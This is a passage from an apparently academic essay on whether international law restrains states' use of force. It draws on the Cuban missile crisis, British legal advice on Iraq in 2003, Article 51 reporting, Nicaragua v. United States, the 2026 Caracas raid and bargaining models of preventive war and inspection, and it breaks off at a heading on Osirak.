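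The evidence on justification is better. A government that expects to have to defend its action has some reason to choose one it can defend. The Kennedy administration expected to answer to allies, the UN and its own public, and it chose its arguments carefully. It left self-defence out of its formal legal case because, Chayes later wrote, relying on it would have implied that each state could decide such questions at its own discretion. American embassies asked for the legal argument so insistently that the State Department sent the full memorandum to all of them. The French writer Raymond Aron recalled in *International Law* that Frederick the Great seized Silesia and left his jurists to justify it afterwards. Kennedy's lawyers at least helped draft the order before it took effect.

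Institutions mattered because the OAS already had members, a voting rule and a meeting place. Rusk took the American case there on 23 October, the day after Kennedy's broadcast. The members voted 19 to 0 for the blockade. Uruguay, whose delegate had been waiting for instructions, joined them on the 24th, the day the navy began to enforce it. Without the Rio Treaty, Washington would have had to collect this support one government at a time. At the UN, Acting Secretary-General U Thant gave the two sides a channel for negotiation.

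### How much did the law contribute?

The blockade also had military and political advantages unrelated to the Charter. Appel reports estimates that an air strike would destroy between about half and 90 per cent of the missiles, and the Soviet Union might fire one that survived. A strike would kill Russians as well as Cubans, and Kennedy's advisers expected the Soviet Union to retaliate elsewhere, perhaps in Berlin. A strike might also lead to an invasion of Cuba. Rusk wanted an action after which both governments could pause, and a blockade allowed that. By the afternoon of 19 October, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and others were saying that the air force could still bomb the sites later if the blockade failed.

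The timing also suggests a limited role for law. One participant at the meeting on 19 October thought the group had reached a tentative decision for a blockade the night before, although Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, quickly objected that he had not agreed. Kennedy did not make the blockade depend on the OAS's support either. According to Colman, Kennedy told congressional leaders on 22 October that if the OAS refused, the United States would have to impose an illegal blockade, though he might then consider declaring war.

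Acheson went furthest in dismissing the law. At a 1963 meeting of the American Society of International Law, he denied that the propriety of the blockade was a legal question. The Soviet Union had challenged the power and prestige of the United States, and in his view "law simply does not deal with such questions of ultimate power". Yet on 19 October 1962 he had made a legal argument himself, calling self-defence an entirely sufficient justification. He had resisted then a reading of the law that would make his preferred option depend on other governments' votes.

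Chayes and Chayes claim only that the legal position contributed to the decision. This is true but a weak claim, because almost any argument made in the room contributed something. Kennedy probably would not have bombed Cuba even if all his lawyers had said that he could, since the fear that some missiles would survive and that the Soviets would retaliate would have remained. The law supported advisers who already had other good arguments, and nothing in the record shows that it outweighed a strong military case by itself.

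Legal advice had a clearer effect on how the United States carried out the blockade. Officials called it a "quarantine" to avoid implying a state of war. They limited it to weapons and related equipment, not food or fuel, and took it to the Organization of American States for a vote. Some of these choices also made sense as ways to calm the crisis, but legal concerns come up repeatedly in the discussion of the name and the vote.

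Much of the testimony comes from people with an interest in the answer. Chayes and Meeker were lawyers describing the importance of legal work. In his memoir, Robert Kennedy credited the OAS vote with changing the United States from an "outlaw" into a country acting lawfully with twenty allies, although at the time he had called the vote political. Meeker's notes are better evidence because he wrote them before anyone knew how the crisis would end.

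### Was the blockade lawful?

If the blockade was illegal, the law may only have led Kennedy to choose a smaller breach over a larger one. Governments had traditionally treated a blockade as an act of war. When Britain and Germany blockaded Venezuela over unpaid debts in 1902, the United States insisted that they could not do so without a state of war. The Office of Legal Counsel (1961) had likewise advised that a blockade was a belligerent act, ordinarily justified only in wartime. The administration gave the blockade another name and limited the list of goods it covered, but Richard Gardner of the American mission to the UN wrote privately that neither could justify it.

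The weakest point in the American legal case was the OAS vote. The Charter lets regional bodies deal with threats to peace, but Article 53 bars them from taking enforcement action without the Security Council's authorisation. American lawyers argued that the OAS measures were not enforcement action in this sense. Chayes, who had identified the same obstacle in September, now defended the blockade in public. Quincy Wright, an American professor, concluded in 1963 that his government had failed in its duties to respect freedom of the seas and to go to the UN before acting alone. Most American lawyers who published a view disagreed with him. Myres McDougal, for example, replied to Wright in *The Soviet-Cuban Quarantine and Self-Defense*, defending the blockade as lawful self-defence.

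Allied governments' lawyers were less convinced. The British government's lawyers generally agreed that this could not be a "pacific", or peacetime, blockade because it stopped the ships of countries uninvolved in the dispute. Lord Dilhorne, the Lord Chancellor, also questioned whether the threat was imminent, since the blockade seemed designed to prevent it from becoming so, which would make the blockade preventive rather than pre-emptive.

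The American argument also looked worse when officials imagined an opponent using it. The United States had nuclear missiles in Turkey, and one of its diplomats at the UN conceded that those missiles and the ones in Cuba were equally legal. Australian officials worried that the Soviet Union might impose a "quarantine" on American weapons in Australia. Six years before the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact invaded Czechoslovakia, Harlan Cleveland, who ran the State Department's office for international organisations, feared that Moscow would use the regional argument to justify sending the alliance's troops against a member that was trying to break away.

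Even so, a blockade that diverted a few ships was much less violent than hundreds of bombing sorties. A government unwilling to obey Article 2(4) fully may still use less force because of it. Chayes's evidence supports this kind of influence better than full compliance.

### Appel's study of crises since 1946

One crisis cannot show whether leaders generally respond to the law, so Appel examined international crises from 1946 to 2005, using a standard database. The database covers cases in which a state sees a threat to its basic values, a higher chance of fighting and limited time to decide. Appel paired the opponents in each crisis, classifying the first state to express dissatisfaction with the status quo as the challenger and the other as the target. This produced 466 of each, though missing data reduced the number he could use in his statistical models.

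The database includes crises that ended without fighting. A study of wars alone would miss the cases in which the law had helped to prevent one.

Appel then judged whether each state had a legal right to use force. He looked at whether it had suffered casualties or damage, whether the attack was isolated or part of a series, whether peaceful alternatives remained, and whether the Security Council had authorised force. He also applied rules on imminent attacks, endangered citizens abroad, civil wars and armed groups. The outcome he measured was whether the state went on to severe clashes or war.

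| State in the crisis | Escalated with a legal right | Escalated without one | Estimated probability with a right | Estimated probability without one |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Challenger | 34 of 46 | 151 of 420 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| Target | 62 of 98 | 88 of 368 | 0.56 | 0.16 |

The estimates control for factors such as alliances, distance, democracy and the seriousness of the dispute. Challengers without a legal right were an estimated 48 per cent less likely to escalate than those with one, and targets without a legal right were 71 per cent less likely. These differences were larger than those for any other factor in the main models. The results barely changed when Appel compared states that were similar in other ways, or when he allowed for each side's decision depending on the other's.

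Appel found that states without a legal right to use force escalated less than states with one, whether or not they had suffered some attack. The comparison matters because states fight back when attacked, and the right of self-defence usually comes from an attack, so the law might have no influence of its own. If states simply answered force with force, then among those without a legal right, the ones that had been attacked should have escalated more than the ones that had not, but they did not.

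This clever test does not remove the problem. Under Appel's rules, an attack must be fairly serious to create a right of self-defence, so the states he classed as attacked but without a right had often suffered only a border incident or an isolated raid. A government may answer a small attack with a small response out of prudence. The test also measured escalation differently in practice. Appel describes the highest level in both tests as severe clashes or war, yet about 40 per cent of challengers reached it in the main test and only 14 per cent in this one.

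A better comparison would hold the size of the attack constant and vary only the legal position. Appel's coding example comes close. In July 2006 the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah fired rockets into Israel, killed soldiers and captured two more. Appel judged this serious enough to count as an armed attack but found that Lebanon was not legally responsible for it. He therefore coded Israel as having no right to use force against Lebanon, but Israel still went to war. One case does not refute a statistical pattern, but many cases like it would suggest that leaders respond to the attack rather than to the law.

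The coding is uncertain too. Appel had to decide after the event whether peaceful alternatives had remained, which the governments themselves often disputed. He also used one set of rules for all sixty years, including a test of a state's responsibility for armed groups that the International Court of Justice set out only in 1986.

Even if the effect is real, Appel's explanation for it is that other states and international organisations are more likely to help a state that has the law on its side, with troops, bases, money or votes, and that leaders anticipate this. In the inequality for a strike, illegality raises C, the cost imposed by others' reactions. This is an enforcement mechanism rather than a managerial one, even though nobody has to order a formal sanction. Consistent with this, the effect was weaker for states that could bear the cost. Among major powers and challengers much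 stronger than their opponents, lacking a legal right was associated with only an 11 to 13 per cent lower probability of escalation, and the statistical evidence was also weaker.

Appel offers the missile crisis as an example of this mechanism, and part of it fits well. Rusk warned that after an unlawful attack "we could find ourselves isolated and the alliances crumbling". But the allies who supported the blockade seldom did so because of their view of the law. Colman shows that the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, asked Kennedy for the best legal case so that Britain's representative at the UN could argue for the American side. Macmillan then told the Canadian prime minister, who had doubts, that legal criticisms were "sterile and irrelevant". The French and West German leaders supported Kennedy without showing interest in the legal question.

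### The British advice on Iraq in 2003

British ministers also sought legal advice before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, and the advice changed as the war approached. Sir John Chilcot's Iraq Inquiry, which reported in 2016, reconstructed the process from government papers and the testimony of those involved.

The dispute was mainly about Security Council Resolution 1441 of November 2002, which declared Iraq in material breach of its disarmament obligations and gave it a final opportunity to comply. The resolution required the Council to meet to consider any further breach, but did not specify whether the Council had to take another decision before anyone used force. The British government argued that a further breach would revive the authority to use force that the Council had given in 1990 over Kuwait. This was real ambiguity of the kind the Chayeses describe, as the Council's members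 had agreed on the text without settling their disagreement.

The Foreign Office's lawyers thought that Britain needed a further decision by the Security Council. Their head, Sir Michael Wood, told Foreign Secretary Jack Straw in January 2003 that using force without the Council's authority would amount to the crime of aggression. Straw replied that he noted the advice but did not accept it. The Attorney General, Lord Goldsmith, whose opinion was authoritative, initially took much the same view as Wood. In a draft he gave Prime Minister Tony Blair on 14 January, he wrote that Resolution 1441 did not authorise force without a further Council decision.

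Goldsmith then discussed the negotiations over the resolution with Britain's ambassador to the UN and, in February, with American government lawyers in Washington. The lawyers told him that the United States had refused any wording that required a second decision. In his formal advice of 7 March, he wrote that a second resolution would be the safest course, but that there was a "reasonable case" for acting without one. He warned that a court might well disagree.

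That was not definite enough for the armed forces. Admiral Sir Michael Boyce, the Chief of the Defence Staff, and the civil service both wanted a clear statement that the operation was lawful. By 13 March Goldsmith had concluded that the better view was that Britain could act without a second resolution. This depended on Iraq having committed further breaches, so his office asked Blair to confirm that it had. Blair's office replied that this was unequivocally his view. Goldsmith gave Parliament a short answer on 17 March, without the doubts he had expressed ten days earlier. The House of Commons approved the war the next day, and the invasion began on 20 March. Elizabeth Wilmshurst, Wood's deputy, resigned.

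The inquiry called the way the government had established a legal basis for the war "far from satisfactory", but it did not rule on whether the war was legal. Goldsmith may have honestly changed his mind. The negotiating history was relevant, and he was not the only lawyer to accept the argument from the earlier resolutions. But the new information came from people who already favoured the American reading, and British troops were deploying while he considered it. Blair had also told President George W. Bush in July 2002 that he would be with him "whatever".

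Chayes, like Goldsmith, had moved from doubt to advocacy as his government's plans became clearer, but their leaders faced different choices. In 1962 the option easier to defend legally also gave Kennedy a reasonable chance of getting the missiles out. In 2003 the more defensible course was to continue the weapons inspections and wait for the Security Council. The United States was not willing to wait, so Blair would have had to abandon the joint operation, and legal doubt was not enough to make him do so.

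### Koh and the lawyers inside government

The theory of transnational legal process developed by Harold Koh, an American law professor, offers an explanation of why governments consult lawyers in such a crisis. Hughes describes the theory as building partly on the Chayeses' work. In *Why Do Nations Obey International Law?* (1997), Koh argues that governments, companies, campaigners and international bodies repeatedly deal with one another and dispute what a rule requires. Each dispute produces an interpretation, which a state may over time absorb into its statutes, court decisions, military manuals and office routines. Its officials then follow the rule largely because it has become part of how their institution works, and they no longer weigh its advantages each time.

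Both governments had absorbed the ban on force to some extent. American officials asked for legal opinions before there was a crisis, and Rostow expected his colleagues' inhibitions to matter. Britain had absorbed the ban more fully, since the head of the armed forces would not proceed without the Attorney General's assurance. This made a favourable legal opinion necessary but did not make it hard to obtain, because everyone who supports a war plan has a reason to press the lawyer who must approve it.

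Leaders can also choose which lawyer to listen to. Robert Kennedy got Katzenbach to speak before Meeker, and Straw rejected his own department's advice. Koh later held Chayes's old job under President Obama. In 2011 he argued that the American air campaign in Libya did not amount to "hostilities" under a domestic law that limits how long a president can fight without Congress's approval. Senior lawyers at the Defense and Justice departments disagreed, but Obama accepted Koh's view.

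These cases support one part of the managerial model. Chayes and Chayes argue that someone inside a government who proposes an outright violation has to give reasons that persuade colleagues who presume the state will follow the rule. Something like this happened on 19 October 1962, when supporters of an air strike had to answer Meeker on the law and Robert Kennedy on Pearl Harbor in front of people who were still undecided. It did not happen in the same way in London. Goldsmith's full advice of 7 March never went to the Cabinet, so most of the ministers who approved the war did not know how uncertain he had been and could not question him about it.

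## Do reports, debates and court rulings restrain the use of force?

The UN Charter has its own versions of the managerial tools, so a government can face questions from other states as well as its own ministers. Other states can challenge the reasons it reports to the Security Council under Article 51. If the attacker and the victim have both accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, the victim can also sue.

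### The record of Article 51 letters

Article 51 does not specify what a report must contain, so a state need only say that it is acting in self-defence. The Charter's drafters hoped that these reports would let the Security Council step in quickly and take over from the defending state. During the Cold War, the superpowers' vetoes usually prevented that, and many states did not bother to report.

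Reporting became more common after the mid-1980s. *The Article 51 Reporting Requirement for Self-Defense Actions* (Green, 2015) attributes this partly to the Security Council's revival at the end of the Cold War and partly to the 1986 ruling in Nicaragua v. United States, which drew attention to a missing report. *Silence and the Use of Force in International Law* (Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum, 2019) describes a Harvard catalogue of more than 400 self-defence letters from 1945 to 2018. The rate of compliance can't be calculated from these letters because nobody keeps a list of the occasions on which states should have reported.

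Green estimated how often states reported their self-defence actions from 1998 to 2013. He found 200 reports, but excluded 103 nearly identical ones from Iraq about American and British flights through its airspace, which left 97. To estimate how many times states had claimed self-defence, he started with a database of armed conflicts and removed purely internal fighting and operations that the Council had authorised. He assumed that states had claimed self-defence in the rest, which gave about 141 claims. Green concluded that states now report most of their self-defence actions.

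Green's figures also support a less favourable reading. States sent 41 of the 97 reports before using any force, and 39 of those only reserved a general right to respond to some threat. The other 56 described force that the state had already used. Even if each of those 56 had concerned a different claim, states would have reported only about 40 per cent of the estimated 141 claims, and many reports covered the same one. In 2001, for example, members of the coalition in Afghanistan each reported the same campaign. The estimate of 141 is rough, so the true rate could be higher or lower. Green found no reports for 2011 and 2012, although he estimated 21 claims in those years. Kenya said in 2011 that it would report its operation in Somalia, but never did.

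States that report are fairly prompt. Of the 56 reports on force already used, states sent ten on the day they began to act, 21 more within a week and another 15 within a month. The United States took six days to report its strike of 2 January 2020 on leaders of Iran's Quds Force in Iraq, according to the Lieber Institute's *The UN Soleimani Report and the U.S. Article 51 Notification*.

The reports contain little that would help anyone judge them. About three-quarters were no longer than two pages. Self-defence must be proportionate, but only three of the 200 reports mentioned this, and only one, from Iran in 2001, seriously tried to show it. Eritrea's eleven-page report in 1998 on its conflict with Ethiopia included one line about its own military response. Some of this brevity is reasonable, since a detailed letter could help the enemy, but some governments may prefer not to defend their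 actions in writing, as Lawfare's *A Call for Article 51 Letters* suggests.

### Who answers the letters?

A letter reporting self-defence does not automatically lead to a Council meeting. In the sixteen years that Green studied, no formal Council decision referred to such a letter, and he found no case of a member mentioning one in an open meeting. The Council took 139 decisions on situations that states had also reported, but it would probably have discussed many of those wars anyway. A Mexican diplomat said he did not know whether the Council did anything with the letters "beyond acting as a filing office".

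Other governments seldom reply either. *Quantum of Silence* (Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum, 2019) concludes that most of what states do and say about the right to use force draws no public response, though it gives no percentage. Some of this silence occurs because the UN does not routinely tell its members when a letter arrives.

The state under attack is the most likely to object. *In 2018-19, cleavages widen over self-defence reported to the Council*, by Sievers and Daws (2019), covers almost two years in which the Council received eight clear reports of self-defence, four of them from Turkey about operations in Syria and Iraq. Syria and Iraq both protested repeatedly, in writing or at Council meetings. Turkey launched a new offensive in Syria in October 2019 and reported that too.

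States now invoke Article 51 more often. In February 2025 Mexico counted at least 78 invocations since 2021, according to Just Security's *The United Nations in Hindsight* (2025). Russia's letter about its 2022 invasion of Ukraine enclosed the speech Vladimir Putin had given that day. India sent no formal letter about its attack on Pakistani territory in May 2025, although its official statements used the language of self-defence.

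Article 51 makes a state give its reasons for using force in self-defence, as jawboning requires, but nobody is responsible for questioning the state further. Self-defence letters have no equivalent of the Montreal Protocol's expert group or the yearly American-Soviet naval review.

The letters do preserve a government's reasons, which can matter later. In two letters, the United States reported its 1987 and 1988 attacks on Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf. In 2003, about fifteen years after the attacks, the International Court of Justice quoted both letters to establish what the United States had claimed, and then rejected the claim.

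### Nicaragua v. United States

The court's best-known case on force arose from the Reagan administration's campaign against Nicaragua. From 1981 the administration armed and trained the Contras, rebels who were trying to overthrow the country's left-wing Sandinista government. In early 1984 the CIA had mines laid in Nicaraguan harbours, and they damaged ships from several countries. Nicaragua went first to the Security Council, where the United States vetoed a resolution on the mining. On 9 April 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States. Its lawyers included Abram Chayes, who had defended the American blockade of Cuba two decades before.

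Nicaragua claimed that the United States was using force against it unlawfully and interfering in its internal affairs. It asked the court to order the United States to stop and to pay compensation. Three days before Nicaragua filed, the United States had announced that its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction would not cover disputes with Central American states for the next two years. But when it accepted that jurisdiction in 1946, it had promised six months' notice of any withdrawal. The judges held it to that promise, and in November 1984 they ruled that they could hear the case.

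In January 1985 the United States withdrew from the proceedings. It said the conflict was a political matter unsuited to a court, and later that year it ended its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. The judges continued without it. An American reservation kept them from applying the Charter directly, so they relied on customary law, which they found contained a similar ban on force.

Before it withdrew from the case, the United States had argued mainly that it was protecting El Salvador, whose rebels were receiving weapons through Nicaragua. In June 1986 the court rejected this defence by twelve votes to three. It held that supplying weapons to rebels was not an armed attack, and that El Salvador had not asked for help in self-defence until long after the American operations began. The judges also noted that the United States had sent the Council no report. They said this did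 not make its actions unlawful under customary law, but could suggest that the government itself did not believe it was acting in self-defence. The American judge, Stephen Schwebel, objected that this reasoning would let aggressors, but not their victims, act covertly, which he called a "bizarre result".

The court ordered the United States to stop and to pay compensation. Under the Charter, a state that wins a case can ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment. Nicaragua asked twice in 1986. Eleven of the fifteen members voted in favour each time, and the United States vetoed both resolutions. The General Assembly, which cannot enforce a judgment, voted 94 to 3 to call for compliance.

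The United States did not comply with the ruling. Two days earlier, the House of Representatives had approved $100 million for the Contras, and the aid still went ahead. Congress stopped military aid in early 1988, after the Iran-Contra scandal over secret arms sales had damaged the administration. The two sides in Nicaragua agreed to a ceasefire that March. The Sandinistas lost an election in 1990. The new government wanted American aid and dropped the claim for compensation in 1991, and the United States never paid any.

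There is little evidence that the court influenced American conduct in these events. The Senate condemned the mining by 84 votes to 12 in April 1984, a month before the judges issued their first order in the case. The CIA had stopped laying mines by then, and anger in Congress is a more likely reason than the lawsuit. The ruling clarified the law, as the managerial model expects dispute settlement to do. But clarity helps only a government that wants to follow the rule, and the Reagan administration left the court when it expected an unfavorable ruling.

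A weaker state has found it harder to ignore such a judgment. In 2005 the court ruled that Uganda had unlawfully used force in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In 2022 it set compensation at $325 million, and Uganda began to pay in yearly instalments. But Ugandan troops had left Congo in 2003, so the judgment did not cause their withdrawal. In March 2022, weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the court ordered it to suspend the invasion. Russia, a permanent member of the Council like the United States, continued the invasion.

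### Regulation by argument and bargaining

Some scholars think the law on force works mostly outside formal rulings. Ian Johnstone, a law professor and former UN official, argued in a 2003 article that debate in the Security Council can influence states even when the Council decides nothing. A government that wants support has to give reasons that others might accept, and a loose community of diplomats, lawyers and officials judges whether its legal argument is plausible. If the argument is implausible, the government loses credibility and sometimes help. Johnstone drew partly on the Chayeses' work and tested his argument on NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo.

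The Security Council had not authorised NATO's bombing campaign over Kosovo, and Russia would have vetoed any authorisation. Most NATO members cited the emergency in Kosovo and earlier resolutions in which the Council had called the situation a threat to peace, and avoided claiming a general right to intervene for humanitarian reasons. The Council voted twelve to three against a Russian resolution demanding an end to the bombing. The need for a respectable argument therefore did not stop the bombing, but it affected what NATO governments said and how widely others could use Kosovo as a precedent.

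Monica Hakimi, an American international lawyer, gives bargaining a larger role. In a 2018 article she argued that the Council regulates force informally, case by case, alongside the Charter's general rules. Its members may signal that they will tolerate a particular operation without authorising it or agreeing that it is lawful. A resolution adopted in November 2015, after the Islamic State attacks in Paris, fits this description. The Council unanimously called on states to take "all necessary measures" against the group in the territory it held in Syria and Iraq, but did not invoke Chapter VII, which it normally invokes when it authorises force. Governments could vote for this text even if they disagreed about whether self-defence covered air strikes on the group.

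Hakimi's account explains why diplomats work so hard on resolutions that seem to settle nothing. This kind of tolerance can also restrain states, since the Council may approve of one operation and not the next. But the air campaign in Syria had been under way for more than a year when the Council voted, and any of the five permanent members could have vetoed a text that criticised its own strikes.

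### Law as a source of justifications

The American political scientist Ian Hurd takes nearly the opposite view, arguing in his 2017 book *How to Do Things with International Law* that the Charter's rules on force permit as well as forbid. They make force in self-defence legitimate, so a government that wants to fight has a strong incentive to call its war self-defence. Powerful states benefit most, because they have the lawyers to develop a broad reading of the rules and the influence to get others to tolerate it. Hurd therefore does not treat the legal justifications that nearly every government gives for its wars as evidence that the law restrains them.

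Hathaway (2023) describes how American presidents have relied more and more on claims of self-defence over the past two decades. Such a claim sounds like international law, but it also helps presidents at home, where it can cover gaps in what Congress has authorised, so it is partly a way around a domestic restraint.

Unanswered letters can even weaken the rule. Lewis and colleagues found that legal scholars who treat other states' silence as significant usually do so to support a wider right to use force. A state reports its own attack and justifies it under a broad theory of self-defence, hardly anyone replies, and a later writer cites the silence as acceptance. Many of the silent governments may never have seen the letter. A report that nobody examines can therefore help to legitimise the next attack, whereas under the managerial model transparency should make violations harder to sustain.

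Johnstone and Hurd both expect governments to argue in legal terms, but they disagree about how much a poor argument harms the government that makes it. The harm probably depends on the state. Appel found a weaker effect for major powers, and a permanent member of the Security Council acting alone can often do without foreign bases, money or votes.

### The raid on Caracas

On 3 January 2026 American aircraft struck military sites in and around Caracas while special forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife, Cilia Flores. The United States flew the couple to New York to face drug-trafficking charges. Dozens of people died in the raid, including, according to Cuba's government, 32 Cubans.

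The Council had no part in the decision. President Donald Trump announced the raid online, and Venezuela asked for an emergency meeting the same day. When the Council met on 5 January, the American ambassador, Mike Waltz, described the raid as a law enforcement operation against two people under indictment and denied that the United States was at war with Venezuela.

The administration had used a different argument a few months earlier. After American forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean on 2 September 2025, Trump told Congress that the attack was self-defence against drug trafficking and that some states in the region were unable or unwilling to deal with the threat, Just Security reports. Calling the Caracas raid an arrest also made the duty to report harder to apply. Article 51 requires states to report only actions taken in self-defence, so a government that says it was making an arrest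 can claim it has nothing to report. But the Charter's ban on force has no exception for arrests, and a state may not send even unarmed police into another country without that country's consent.

Before the operation, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in a December 2025 opinion that the president could order it under American law, but did not decide whether it would violate international law. International law played a much smaller role here than in the Cuban missile crisis.

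Many governments objected. Russia and China demanded Maduro's release. Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico, Spain and Uruguay issued a joint statement rejecting the operation, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, warned of a dangerous precedent. Argentina welcomed the operation. Several American allies were evasive about its legality. The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, said he would shed no tears for Maduro's government but would not say whether the raid was lawful, and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, called the legal question complex. France's foreign minister, however, said the raid broke the ban on force. The Security Council met but passed no resolution, and the United States could have vetoed one.

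Maduro stayed in an American jail. Within days Trump told The New York Times, "I don't need international law," and said that only his own morality could stop him. Waltz had still offered the Council a legal argument, as Hurd would expect. Johnstone's theory fits the case less well, since most experts found the argument weak and the United States faced few visible consequences for it. The reaction may yet make other states less willing to cooperate with Washington, but such a slow effect would have been easy to discount beforehand.

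As in the 1980s, Congress came closer than the UN to imposing a limit. The Senate voted in January to take up a resolution that would have required congressional approval for further military action in Venezuela. It dropped the measure a week later, after two Republican senators changed their votes.

### Before the decision or after it?

The duty to report under Article 51 begins only once a state has acted. It could still influence the decision to use force if leaders knew beforehand that they would have to explain themselves. Reports sent on the first day of fighting show that some governments prepare their explanation before they attack. Turkey, for instance, reported its Syrian operations of January 2018 and October 2019 on the days they began. But a government that had already decided to attack could equally have drafted its letter in advance just to meet the requirement.

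Attacks that leaders called off would be better evidence, but they are hard to find because a government need not report an attack it did not make. One case comes from Britain in August 2013, when Prime Minister David Cameron wanted to join American air strikes on Syria after a chemical attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. His government published a summary of its legal position and asked the House of Commons to support military action in principle. The Commons refused by 285 votes to 272, and Britain stayed out. Memories of Iraq probably mattered more than the law, but ministers had to give their reasons, including legal ones, to MPs who could still vote against it.

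Nothing in the Charter gives other states that power over a government that claims self-defence, and even the domestic check proved optional under Cameron's successor, Theresa May. In April 2018 she joined American and French strikes on Syria after another chemical attack. Her government again published a legal position based on humanitarian need, but Parliament did not debate the strikes until two days after they took place.

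## Does inspection reduce the motive for a preventive strike?

Article 51 reports come too late to prevent an attack, but weapons inspectors can work for years before anyone decides on one. Inspection is therefore the managerial tool with the best chance of averting a preventive strike. Supporters of enforcement also want inspection, because nobody can punish an undetected breach. Dai points out that almost every way of securing compliance depends on some information about who is complying.

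A government that fears a rival's weapons programme may drop its plans to attack if inspectors show that none exists. It may still attack if it mainly worries about what the rival will do in five years, after the inspectors have left.

### Why states fight instead of bargaining

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the fact that both sides lose lives and money in a war. If two governments knew how a war between them would end, they could agree on that outcome in advance and avoid those losses. An explanation of war between rational governments must therefore show what stopped them from making such a deal. The two answers Fearon finds convincing are missing information and commitment problems. He allows that some disputed things, such as a throne, may be impossible to divide, but thinks governments can usually compensate the loser.

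Governments lack information about each other's strength because each has reason to hide or exaggerate its own. In 1903 Russia refused to compromise with Japan over Korea and Manchuria, largely because its leaders thought Japan was too weak to dare attack. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan also had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region than Russia had about Japan's. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan might have ruined its war plan by explaining it.

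A commitment problem is a state's inability to promise credibly that it will not exploit greater power later. It can cause war even if neither side is hiding anything. In a made-up example that follows the logic of Fearon's model, two states dispute something worth 1 a year, or 20 in total at a discount factor of 0.95. The declining state would have an 80 per cent chance of winning a war this year, but only 30 per cent from next year on. A war would cost it 3.

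If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 13, which is 80 per cent of 20, minus the cost of the war. If it waits, the rising state can give it at most this year's whole prize, which is worth 1. From next year the rising state has to offer only enough to prevent a war, which is worth about 3. Waiting is therefore worth less than 4. The rising state would promise a generous share for ever, but nobody could make it keep that promise once it was stronger.

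Powell (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power also underlie the other commitment problems Fearon describes, including wars over strategic territory such as the Golan Heights. Inspectors can do nothing about a shift that comes from economic growth, but if the shift would come from a weapons programme, the rising state could decide not to start one, and inspectors could check that it had not.

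### Attacking on suspicion

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) builds on this difference. A state that starts a secret nuclear programme wants the finished bomb, since the programme alone only costs money and invites attack. If its rival could see the programme begin, and would rather go to war than live with the bomb, the state would gain nothing by starting. With perfect transparency, the threat of preventive war would therefore deter the state from starting, and the rival would have no reason to attack.

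If a state might be able to hide a nuclear weapons programme until the bomb is ready, it has a reason to try. Its rival knows this, so a lack of evidence does not fully reassure the rival, which may attack on suspicion.

Inspection reduces the motive for a preventive strike more when inspectors are more likely to find a secret programme. Suppose a government thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that its rival has such a programme, and that inspectors would find it half the time. If they find nothing, the chance drops only to 25 per cent. If inspectors would find a programme nine times out of ten, the chance drops to about 6 per cent. A government that considers the rival's bomb ten times as bad as a war would attack whenever the chance was above 10 per cent. It would therefore attack after the weaker inspections but not the stronger ones, even though the weaker inspections would leave a 75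 per cent chance that no programme existed.

Debs and Monteiro also find that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely a state is to launch one against a target that is not arming. The prospect of an effective attack deters most states from starting a weapons programme, but it also makes attacking on suspicion more attractive.

In this argument, inspection deters the programme only when backed by a threat of attack. If the rival could not bear the consequences of attacking, even perfect detection would not deter the programme. This is closer to the enforcement model than to the managerial one, although the rival does not carry out the threat as long as inspection works.

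Not every kind of uncertainty makes war more likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* examines states that have to estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities. It finds that they fight less often than standard models predict, because those models assume states foresee the shift. A general fear of decline seems less likely to lead to war than a specific suspicion that a rival has a hidden laboratory.

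### Inspections that help an attacker

If transparency keeps the peace, a state with nothing to hide should accept as much inspection as its rival wants. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why it may refuse. In their model, state A watches state B, which may secretly try to arm. Let λ be the chance that B gets the weapon in a given period of trying, and τ the chance that A catches B in a period when the attempt has not yet succeeded. Each period of trying costs B an amount k. W is what B would gain from having the weapon, compared with being caught and punished, and S is what the two sides together save by having a deal. With d as the discount factor, A can offer B enough to stop it cheating if

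d × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ dλW − k

The left side is the most B can lose by cheating, and the right side is its temptation to cheat. Suppose d is 0.95, S is 4, W is 10 and k is 0.5. If B has a 20 per cent chance of success in each period, a deal requires at least a 21 per cent chance of catching it. If B has a 40 per cent chance of success, the required chance of catching it rises to 78 per cent. A country that already has skilled nuclear engineers therefore needs much closer watching than one that is still training them.

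B could in principle always admit enough inspectors, but they may learn where B keeps its air defences, how its leader's bodyguards work or how few shells it has. Beyond some level of openness, A would gain more by using that knowledge to attack than by keeping the deal. If B could safely allow only a 50 per cent chance of detection in the example, a deal would be possible with the slower programme but not with the faster one. This is again a commitment problem, but here the inspecting state, A, cannot credibly promise to keep the deal.

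The problem is worse when the banned activity takes place near other secrets. Enrichment plants and reactors are large and few, so inspectors can watch them without seeing much else. A government needs less space to turn the material into a bomb and could do it at almost any military base, so inspectors would have to visit many bases. A neutral inspectorate that reported only whether B was complying could solve the problem, but B would have to trust it to keep A's spies out.

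Coe and Vaynman find the same obstacle between the world wars. The Washington Naval Treaty needed no inspectors because nobody could hide a battleship that took years to build. Excess tonnage on a cruiser was easier to hide but mattered less. Britain resisted inspection of its other forces because its stocks were low. If France saw what the navy minister called the "bareness of the cupboard", it might stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

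The 1987 American-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows that careful design can help keep inspections from exposing military secrets. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology. It later devised a sensor for one missile factory that would detect banned missiles leaving the plant without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders decided that their generals were objecting more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect the country. Both governments wanted the treaty by then, and neither was planning to attack the other.

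### Osirak

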